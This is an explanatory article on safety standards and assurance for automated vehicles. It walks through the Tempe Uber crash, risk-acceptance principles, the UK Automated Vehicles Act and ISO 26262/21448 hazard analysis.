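# Safety standards and assurance for autonomous vehicles and robots: why fault tolerance and test coverage cannot be complete

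## What an automated driving system decides and how it can fail

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, while active, performs the whole task of driving a road vehicle. Safety assurance means establishing, before and after release, that the vehicle will seldom fail and will do little harm when it does. Standards bodies publish requirements for this work, developers test and analyse their vehicles against them, and regulators or outside assessors may review the results. Robots that share space with people have their own standards, based on many of the same ideas.

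Much of the vocabulary for road vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), or J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. It defines six levels of driving automation by the roles assigned to the person and the system. At Level 0, a person does all the driving but may get momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both. At both levels, the person must keep watching the road and correct the feature's mistakes. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task, including watching the road, and the term ADS applies only to these levels. A Level 3 system still needs a person who is ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures, by bringing the car to a stable stop if necessary,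 but works only in certain conditions. A Level 5 system doesn't have that restriction. The levels don't measure how safe a system is.

The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the ODD of the automated cars that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber limited the cars to routes it had mapped in advance, on urban and rural roads other than highways, at speeds of up to 45 mph. They could drive by day or night, in any weather short of heavy rain or snow. The software enforced only the route, and Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to enforce the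 other limits.

### From sensors to brakes

Suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk at 30 mph as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. For the car to yield, its software has to sense the pedestrian, predict their movement, plan a response and control the car to carry it out.

Sensing turns the scene into a list of objects. Uber's cars had a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, eight radars, which do the same with radio waves, and eleven cameras. The software combined their data, tracked each object, calculated its speed and heading, and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Prediction then estimates where each object will move over the next few seconds. According to the NTSB, Uber's software based this on the object's recent positions and a goal typical of its label. For an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane,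 the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Planning compares the predicted paths with the car's own intended path and changes the car's speed or direction where they cross. Control converts the new plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The early stages must be quick because a delay of a few seconds can turn ordinary braking into an emergency stop. To stop within distance *d*, a car travelling at speed *v* needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, stopping within 50 metres requires 1.8 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is ordinary braking. Stopping within 15 metres requires 6.0 m/s², which is an emergency stop. At that speed, the car covers the 35-metre difference in 2.6 seconds.

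Developers usually train a neural network on labelled examples for the sensing stage, because it is very hard to write down which patterns of pixels and laser returns make a pedestrian. Prediction may be learned, written as rules, or a mixture. Planning and control have traditionally relied on written rules and equations, such as a cap on braking force or an instruction to stop at a red light, but developers have moved more of this work into learned models, and some now train a single network to go from sensor data to a planned path. In Uber's 2018 software, the goals attached to each label and the thresholds for emergency braking look like written rules, although the NTSB does not divide the software into written and learned parts. Engineers can read a written rule and judge whether it is sensible, but they mostly have to run a trained network to find out what it does.

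### Hazards, risk and two kinds of checking

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) examine an emergency braking system that brakes when nothing is in the way. The car behind may then hit the vehicle, or a passenger may fall. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. It can refer to a single traffic situation or to the average over all driving, for example as a rate of fatal accidents. Residual risk is what remains after engineers have added all their measures to reduce it. Safety means the absence of *unreasonable* risk, so a safe vehicle still carries some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is reasonable.

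Engineers check a system against its hazards through verification, which tests whether they built what the specification describes, and validation, which tests whether the specification was the right one. For example, a specification might require the car to begin braking within half a second of labelling something in its path as a pedestrian. Engineers can verify this by timing the response. They need validation to find out whether the car reliably labels real people in the road as pedestrians and whether half a second is soon enough.

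### Three sources of failure

The most familiar source of failure is a working part that breaks. SAE International's examples include a radar that can no longer detect objects reliably, a computing module that fails, and the loss of the main electrical supply. The system may be able to handle such a failure through self-diagnosis or a spare part.

A design error is a mistake that engineers build into a product. Suppose a programmer passes a distance in feet to braking software that expects metres. Every car with that software has the mistake from its first day, even though no part has worn out, and will repeat it whenever the same circumstances recur. Because the product departs from what its designers specified, sufficiently thorough verification would expose the mistake.

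A functional insufficiency can make a system behave hazardously even when everything works as built. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) distinguishes insufficiencies of specification, where the intended behaviour is itself inadequate, from insufficiencies of performance, where an element such as a sensor or classifier is not good enough for the job. Either can lie dormant until a circumstance in the world, called a triggering condition, causes it to produce hazardous behaviour, as low sun shining into a camera might. Separate standards cover malfunctions and functional insufficiencies, but ISO (2022) makes an acceptable level of safety depend on controlling the hazards from both.

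An insufficient specification can look like a design error, since an engineer who forgot a case has, in everyday English, made an error. The practical test is to compare the system's behaviour with its specification. If they differ, the fault is in how the system was built. If they agree and somebody still gets hurt, either the specification was insufficient or the technology could not do what the task required.

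### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car was on a mapped route at just under 45 mph, within the limits Uber had set. Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected its performance, and the ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

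The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. According to the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's own data, the driving system then repeatedly changed how it labelled her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
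| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The software never labeled her a pedestrian. A wrong label need not have been fatal, because she was walking steadily across the road and her successive positions would have shown this. But Uber had designed the software to discard an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, so after each change the software usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed she had the typical goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane,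 parallel to the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. A stable pedestrian label would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from their observed movement, and only while the label stayed the same.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her on the right, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to prevent unintended braking,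 but it increased the risk of braking too late. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second, and the operator received no alert when the delay began.

After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would make the impact less severe. The limits made the collision almost unavoidable. Braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s², and the software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

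The Volvo came from the factory with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results are optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it.

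The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, rather than any of the problems described above. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The finding is consistent with a functional insufficiency in the software, because Uber knew that a system under development would make mistakes and relied on a person to catch them. The operator was therefore a safety measure herself, and the residual risk depended on how well people watch a machine that rarely requires intervention. According to the NTSB's reading of the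 research, they do this very poorly.

The system had both kinds of insufficiency that ISO defines. The classifier's unstable labels were a performance insufficiency. The discarded history, the missing goal of crossing and the lack of braking when it could only reduce harm were choices in the specification, which the software implemented correctly. The one-second delay also worked as specified, so it would have passed a verification test that same evening.

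Uber's repairs support this, since they replaced no faulty component. The company kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the delay, allowed hard braking to lessen an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation, the revised software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Because Uber was testing its own fix on a case it already knew, the result is weak evidence about any other case. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

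People at Uber had foreseen the triggering condition in the Tempe crash, a jaywalking pedestrian, but the software's specification made no proper provision for it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Their operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers during tests and that their training included how to deal with them.

### Two ideals

A system with perfect tolerance would rule out a crash like this because it would stay safe under every fault and every variation in conditions. Let *F* be the set of all faults and combinations of faults, including "no fault", and let *C* be the set of all conditions the vehicle can meet. Perfect tolerance requires safe behaviour for every pairing of a member of *F* with a member of *C*. In Tempe, that would have meant responding safely to the woman with the bicycle however the software classified her, including with a failed lidar,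 worn brakes or an operator looking at her phone. The definition includes the "no fault" pairings because functional insufficiencies can make a system unsafe even when nothing has failed.

The other ideal, complete test coverage, concerns what people know about a system. Coverage is the share of a defined set of items that tests have exercised. For safety, it is complete when the set contains every relevant situation and tests have exercised them all. For a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road, the relevant situations would include every combination of walking speed, angle, distance, lighting and the car's approach speed that could change what the car does, along with any faults that might be present.

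Complete test coverage would prove perfect fault tolerance if the vehicle passed every test and would behave the same way each time a situation recurred. But a vehicle could be perfectly fault tolerant even if no one had tested it, and a mathematical proof, where engineers can construct one, might show this without a test for every case.

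## How much risk is acceptable

Any moving car can hit someone who steps out too close for it to stop. At 20 mph, or 8.9 metres per second, hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 5 metres, so even a car that reacted instantly would hit a child who ran out 3 metres ahead, unless it had room to swerve. Driving more slowly reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, gives another reason for calling zero collisions unrealistic: automated cars will sometimes behave differently from people, which may create new risks in mixed traffic.

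Insisting on zero risk would also cause deaths. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), an article from the American research organisation RAND, put US road deaths at about 30,000 a year and argued that waiting for perfect machines would keep "far-from-perfect human drivers" at the wheel. Standards therefore require only the absence of *unreasonable* risk. ISO's standard on functional insufficiencies requires the developer to set and justify an acceptance criterion, the level of risk below which it will treat the system as acceptable.

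### Five principles

Betschinske and colleagues list four principles that the ISO standard offers as justification. A fifth principle, the competent and careful driver, comes from traffic law.

*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), a rule from British workplace safety law, requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents is worth. Suppose a better night camera would add £20 million to the cost of a fleet and prevent 20 deaths, or £1 million per death. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the developer must fit the camera. It would probably have to do so even at £3 million per death, because only a grossly higher cost would justify leaving the camera out. ALARP involves no comparison with human drivers, so a fleet much safer than people would still fail if its developer had left out a cheap improvement.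 A dangerous fleet could pass if nothing affordable would improve it, so safety engineers usually add an upper limit on risk.

*Minimal endogenous mortality* (MEM) starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which in rich countries means older children and young teenagers. A new technology must not add noticeably to that rate. European railway engineers conventionally set the rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and let one technology add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. Human driving would far exceed this limit. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, which is nearly 12 per 100,000.

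The French railway principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in use. It is also called GAME, with "equivalent" in place of "as good". Because the requirement applies to overall safety, a developer can offset an increase in one hazard with a decrease in another. The existing system can be another machine rather than a human driver, so the maker of a new emergency brake can use the acceptance criterion of an established one.

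*Positive risk balance* always compares the machine with people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace it to a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated cars was justifiable only if they were expected to cause less harm than human driving. By that wording, a car exactly as safe as a human driver would satisfy GAMAB but not positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen use a looser definition that requires the car only to be "no less safe".

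The *competent and careful human driver* is the standard of conduct that British law uses to judge whether a person is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The draft UN regulation of 2026 on automated driving adopts the same standard. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

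### A criterion from crash statistics

To turn a comparison with human drivers into a number, engineers can start with the average distance between crashes. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, an example in the ISO standard calculates this distance, *B*, from the total distance driven in a year, *M*, and the number of crashes in that year, *A*:

*B* = *M* / *A*

The same calculation works for deaths. Koopman and Widen give a US figure of about one death per 74 million miles. A developer that wanted its cars to be twice as safe as that would apply a safety factor of 2 and allow no more than one death per 148 million miles, or 6.8 per billion miles.

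That baseline includes drunk drivers, and a regulator might want to exclude them. Suppose they account for 30 per cent of deaths but 2 per cent of miles. The remaining drivers then travel 0.98*M* with 0.70*A* deaths, so they travel 1.4 times as far per death, or about 104 million miles. With the same safety factor, the criterion becomes one death per 207 million miles.

The choice of place matters even more. Koopman and Widen put the British figure at one death per 192 million miles, 2.6 times as many miles per death as in the United States. Within Pennsylvania, they report that the death rate on the most dangerous type of road is five times the rate on the safest. A fleet that kept to the safest roads could therefore have a lower death rate than the state average while driving no better than people do on those roads.

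Vehicle age can also distort the comparison. Koopman and Widen describe an automated fleet that beats the average human driver by 10 per cent only because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same car would do better than the computer. Koopman and Widen also cite an analysis by Goodall (2023) in which, after adjustment, early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than off, although the cars still did much better than the US fleet as a whole. Isolating the effect of the automated driver requires comparing it with a person in an equally well-equipped car.

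In ISO's example, needless emergency braking must not happen more often than people cause rear-end collisions. Engineers use a high estimate of *M* and a low estimate of *A*, which makes the required distance longer and the criterion stricter. They also correct for collisions in which the driver in front had good reason to brake. The criterion is cautious in one respect, since most needless braking doesn't end in a crash. The developer must repeat this process for each kind of hazardous behaviour, then collect enough test miles to show that the vehicle meets each criterion.

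### Average risk and risk in one situation

An average can conceal a very dangerous situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves passing a stopped school bus. An automated fleet is 100 times as dangerous as people on those miles and half as dangerous everywhere else. Relative to human driving, its average risk is

0.9999 × 0.5 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.51

so it appears almost twice as safe as people. Betschinske and colleagues call the average *macroscopic* risk and the risk in a single scenario *microscopic* risk. Developers normally apply GAMAB, MEM and positive risk balance to averages. They can apply ALARP to each hazard, and the competent and careful driver to each situation.

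The difference matters when a fleet halves total deaths but kills more pedestrians. In a hypothetical country of 60 million people, human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, 800 in vehicles and 200 on foot. After automated cars replace all the drivers, the annual toll falls to 500, with 200 people killed in vehicles and 300 on foot.

This fleet satisfies GAMAB and has a positive risk balance, because 500 deaths is fewer than 1,000. It also meets the MEM limit on average, at 0.83 deaths per 100,000 people, although somebody who often walks beside busy roads might face a higher risk. Under ALARP, the developer must still fit a £200 sensor if it would prevent most of the pedestrian deaths. Whether the fleet meets the careful-driver standard depends on how the 300 people died. If the cars failed to detect people whom a careful driver would have seen, the fleet falls short, however many passengers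 it saves.

Koopman and Widen call this *risk transfer* and doubt that the public would accept it, particularly when the group that loses is already vulnerable. Unlike the passengers, the pedestrians neither chose the ride nor benefit from it. But if the fleet were rejected to spare 100 pedestrians a year, 600 more vehicle occupants would die. That is a strong reason for approval if nobody can make the cars safer for pedestrians, but a much weaker one if the developer could fix the problem in six months. A regulator therefore needs to know about possible improvements as well as the two death tolls.

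### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), places the collision within two blocks of the school during morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries.

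Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, a car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. The trade publication The Robot Report noted that Waymo had released no video, so outsiders can't easily check the comparison.

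NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also expects to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, whether they keep to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. Waymo's comparison deals with the response once the child appeared, so it doesn't show that a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph at that point.

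Rough arithmetic suggests that slowing down earlier could have greatly reduced the impact speed. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. In mph, the square of the Waymo car's speed fell from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. If the car had started braking at the same point from 16 mph (256 when squared), it would have almost stopped by the time it reached the child. For the modelled human driver, the square fell from 289 to 196, a drop of 93. If that driver had already slowed to 10 mph because of the crossing guard and the parked cars, the impact speed would have been below 3 mph, even ignoring the shorter distance the car would cover while the driver reacted. These figures assume that the child would have been in the same place, and Waymo's speeds are approximate. But they suggest that a driver with ordinary reactions who slowed down early could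 have hit the child at a lower speed than the Waymo car did, despite the car's faster reactions.

The collision barely affects whether Waymo has a positive risk balance, because a single minor injury hardly changes a fleet's average. It matters more under ALARP, because slowing from 17 to 10 mph for 200 metres adds only about 18 seconds to a trip, a small delay to accept near a school at drop-off time. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), published on 9 November, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

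### The argument for early release

The best-known case for accepting imperfect cars comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy of releasing automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Their argument has five premises:

1. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone.
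2. A car that is 10 per cent safer reduces expected deaths on every mile it takes over from a person.
3. Automated cars improve with experience, and they gain experience faster when many people use them.
4. People take decades to replace their cars, so a later release also delays the benefits of a nearly perfect car.
5. The best policy is the one that leads to the fewest deaths in total.

Kalra and Groves tested the argument on 500 possible futures with different rates of adoption, improvement and traffic growth. The 10 per cent policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under every combination they explored, according to a passage from their report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

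RAND's 2017 article describes two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and account for 80 per cent of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then spread faster, accounting for 80 per cent of miles after 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

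Very little of that benefit comes from the cars being 10 per cent safer at first. If automated cars drove 1 per cent of US miles and were 10 per cent safer, they would prevent about 37 of 37,000 deaths a year. The larger numbers depend on later improvement and on how many people use the cars. After 2040, the cars are about equally safe in both futures, so the difference from then on comes mainly from the 20-year head start in adoption. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) documents the model and explains that users supply the rates of adoption and improvement, which the model doesn't predict. Agreement across 500 futures shows that the conclusion holds under many different assumptions, but not that releasing a real car early would speed up its improvement or adoption as much as the model's users suppose.

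Koopman and Widen object to exposing today's road users to more danger so that later ones will be safer. Their objection applies fully to releasing cars that are still *worse* than human drivers. It has less force against Kalra and Groves's proposal, since cars that are 10 per cent safer already benefit today's road users on average. But some groups could still be worse off, like the pedestrians in the example above. Regulators also have to know that the cars really are 10 per cent safer, and RAND's article concedes that there is no accepted method for finding out. If the cars were 10 per cent more dangerous instead, driving the same 1 per cent of miles would cause 37 more deaths a year.

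Koopman and Widen define negligence as behaviour that falls short of the care a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. A driver who runs a stop sign and kills somebody can't defend himself by pointing to 20 years of careful driving, and they argue that a computer driver shouldn't be able to rely on its fleet's average either. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a regulator can act on a pattern of conduct without waiting for crash totals. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses with their red lights flashing. In November 2026, Reuters reported that NHTSA was reviewing the repair because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. A defender of early release could accept this and still argue that courts should compensate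 victims, and regulators order repairs, while the rest of the fleet keeps driving. That works as long as each defect can be repaired and is found before it does much harm.

Public trust may require a larger margin than 10 per cent. Koopman and Widen cite Liu and colleagues (2018), who found that people might tolerate automated cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She said the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the report.

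### The British statutory test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines a standard of driving with a condition on overall road safety. To pass its "self-driving test", a vehicle must be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. Section 1 of the Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with "an acceptably low risk" of a traffic infraction. Since these definitions don't say what is acceptable, section 2 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. Ministers must frame it with a view to securing two outcomes:

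- authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers; and
- road safety in Great Britain will be better with these vehicles in use than it would otherwise be.

Automated cars could be safer per mile than human drivers and still increase the total number of deaths. Suppose they caused 10 per cent fewer deaths per mile than the drivers they replaced, but were so convenient that people travelled 20 per cent further. Deaths would then rise by 8 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

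The Department for Transport's draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, sets the standard as equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had thought this too low for such capable machines. The department replied that nobody has defined or can measure a higher standard, and that imposing one would depart from the draft UN regulation and delay the safety benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British fleets will be too small for some years to give statistically significant results and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road.

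The draft has ten principles about how vehicles should behave, such as responding to hazards proactively and adapting to the weather. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. This may not follow, because a vehicle can behave well throughout an assessment and still fail in a situation the assessors never tried.

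The sixth principle, on risk transfer, says vehicles should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The imaginary fleet that killed 50 per cent more pedestrians would probably fail this, but the draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so a small increase might pass. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts, argue that vehicles should have to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than "seeking" to do so as the draft says. The technology trade body techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, supports the careful-driver standard and the focus on behaviour, but wants more guidance on how officials will apply them.

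The consultation closed in September 2026, and the department is analysing the responses. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects ministers to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027. Under the Act, the transport secretary cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle until both Houses approve the statement.

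## What the road-vehicle standards require

A developer that has set an acceptable level of risk still has to find its vehicle's hazards, reduce them and show that the remaining risk is low enough. Four ISO documents guide this work, divided mainly by the source of failure. ISO 26262 covers broken parts and design errors, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to components that use AI, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. ISO/TS 5083 covers a Level 3 or Level 4 ADS as a whole. All four are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. For more specific dangers, ISO points engineers to other standards, such as ISO/SAE 21434 for hacking and IEC 60825 for eye damage from a lidar's laser beam.

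### Faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, requires engineers to begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the ways a system could malfunction and combine each resulting hazard with a driving situation, because the same malfunction may be harmless in an empty car park but deadly on a motorway. They then rate each combination on three scales.

| Factor | Question | Scale |
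|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could somebody be hurt? | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) |
| Exposure | How often is the car in this situation? | E0 (practically never) to E4 (more than 10 per cent of operating time) |
| Controllability | How many drivers could avoid the harm? | C0 (practically all) to C3 (fewer than 90 per cent) |

Suppose a fault in an electric car's motor controller could make the car surge forward in town traffic. The surge could kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their time in town traffic, so the exposure is E4. If the engineers estimate that between 90 and 99 per cent of drivers would brake in time, the controllability is C2.

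Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. The standard sets out the levels in a table. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut: add the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is 6 or less, or any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough. The surge scores 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, or ASIL C. If it could happen only in a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year (E1), it would score 6 and get no ASIL, even though it could still kill.

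Engineers write a safety goal for each hazardous event that has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) and derive all other safety requirements from these goals, according to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020). For example, a goal might be that the motor must never drive the car forward without a command.

The ASIL determines how strictly the developer must protect that goal. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ violations per hour from random hardware failures, or less than one per 100 million hours of operation. The ASIL C target allows ten times as many. A million private cars that each run for 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, so at the ASIL D limit they would have four such violations a year. The US rate of one death per 74 million miles is about one per 2.5 million hours if traffic averages 30 mph. The ASIL D limit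 is about 40 times lower, and not every violation would kill somebody. Engineers calculate the violation rate from data on how often the individual electronic parts fail, rather than by driving 100 million hours.

The hardware target doesn't apply to software, because nobody knows in advance how often the circumstances that expose a programming mistake will arise. A car can therefore meet the target and still contain a dangerous bug. For software, ISO 26262 prescribes methods of design, review and testing, with stricter methods at higher ASILs.

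Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risks from different hazards. If a car had 20 safety goals and only just met the ASIL D limit on each, the total would be 2 × 10⁻⁷ violations an hour. That is half the hourly rate of deaths in the comparison above, while the limit for a single goal is a fortieth of that rate.

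### Controllability without a driver

In a driverless car, nobody can brake when the motor surges. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262*, the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 at Level 3 and above, because the person inside may, for example, be blind or never have learned to drive. The surge then scores 10 instead of 9, which makes it an ASIL D hazard with a hardware target ten times stricter.

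Once almost every hazard is rated C3, the rating no longer separates problems that most people could have handled from those that nobody could. Engineers can still carry out the analysis. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) does so for a Level 4 vehicle that works without human supervision at roadworks on motorway hard shoulders, but that is a much narrower job than driving a robotaxi around a city.

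*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two additional measures. *Transferability* is the car's ability to switch from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state in time. *Predictability* is how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate the car's next move before they have to commit to their own.

Shinde and colleagues grade transferability from T0 (a seamless switch) to T3 (no workable fallback). A developer would have to report the success rate for each kind of fault and each set of driving conditions, because a fallback that works on one road may fail on another. Suppose engineers design a car to pull on to the hard shoulder after a fault and claim T1. On a bridge with no shoulder, the car can only stop in its lane, which might merit T2. Shinde and colleagues would record a gap of one class,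 and the developer would have to qualify its claim, test further or keep the car off such bridges.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate hazards as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms, because the rating determines how reliable those mechanisms must be. If a good fallback lowered the rating, the developer could build that fallback to a lower standard. The proposal avoids this problem only if developers treat the new classes as extra evidence and leave controllability at C3.

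### The ISO 21448 loop

According to ISO, the 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses faults that make the car depart from it. ISO 21448 addresses the safety of the intended functionality itself, which engineers call SOTIF. Its activities form a loop, summarised by Betschinske and colleagues. For a driverless shuttle in a town, it might go like this:

1. Engineers specify the shuttle and list the hazardous behaviour it could show, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. They may drop a behaviour if people can generally control it or if it cannot hurt anyone.
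2. For each behaviour that remains, they set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of pedestrian collisions per million miles.
3. They look for functional insufficiencies that could cause the behaviour, and for the conditions that would trigger them. They find that low sun can wash out the camera's image.
4. If the risk is too high, they modify the shuttle or restrict its use. They could add a radar, or keep the shuttle off east-facing streets just after sunrise. They then return to the first step, because a radar brings new hazards, such as braking for a metal drain cover.
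5. Once the design looks good enough, they choose test methods and validation targets, then test the known hazardous scenarios. They check sensing, planning and braking separately before testing the whole shuttle with pedestrians crossing in low sun.
6. They search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed, for example through long periods of driving on public roads or by varying known scenarios at random.
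7. They review the evidence and recommend for or against release, with an argument for why the residual risk is acceptable.
8. After release, they monitor the fleet. A newly discovered hazard or a change in traffic law can reopen the risk evaluation.

According to *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), engineers use the hazards from the hazard analysis but not their ASILs. A hazard's ASIL determines how carefully the developer must guard against faults, so it does not apply when a camera is dazzled by the sun but has no fault.

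ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while using a Level 2 feature. The operator's distraction in Tempe was a similar problem. The standard does not cover deliberate abuse. The 2021 draft gave the example of a driver who uses a fake hand to fool a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

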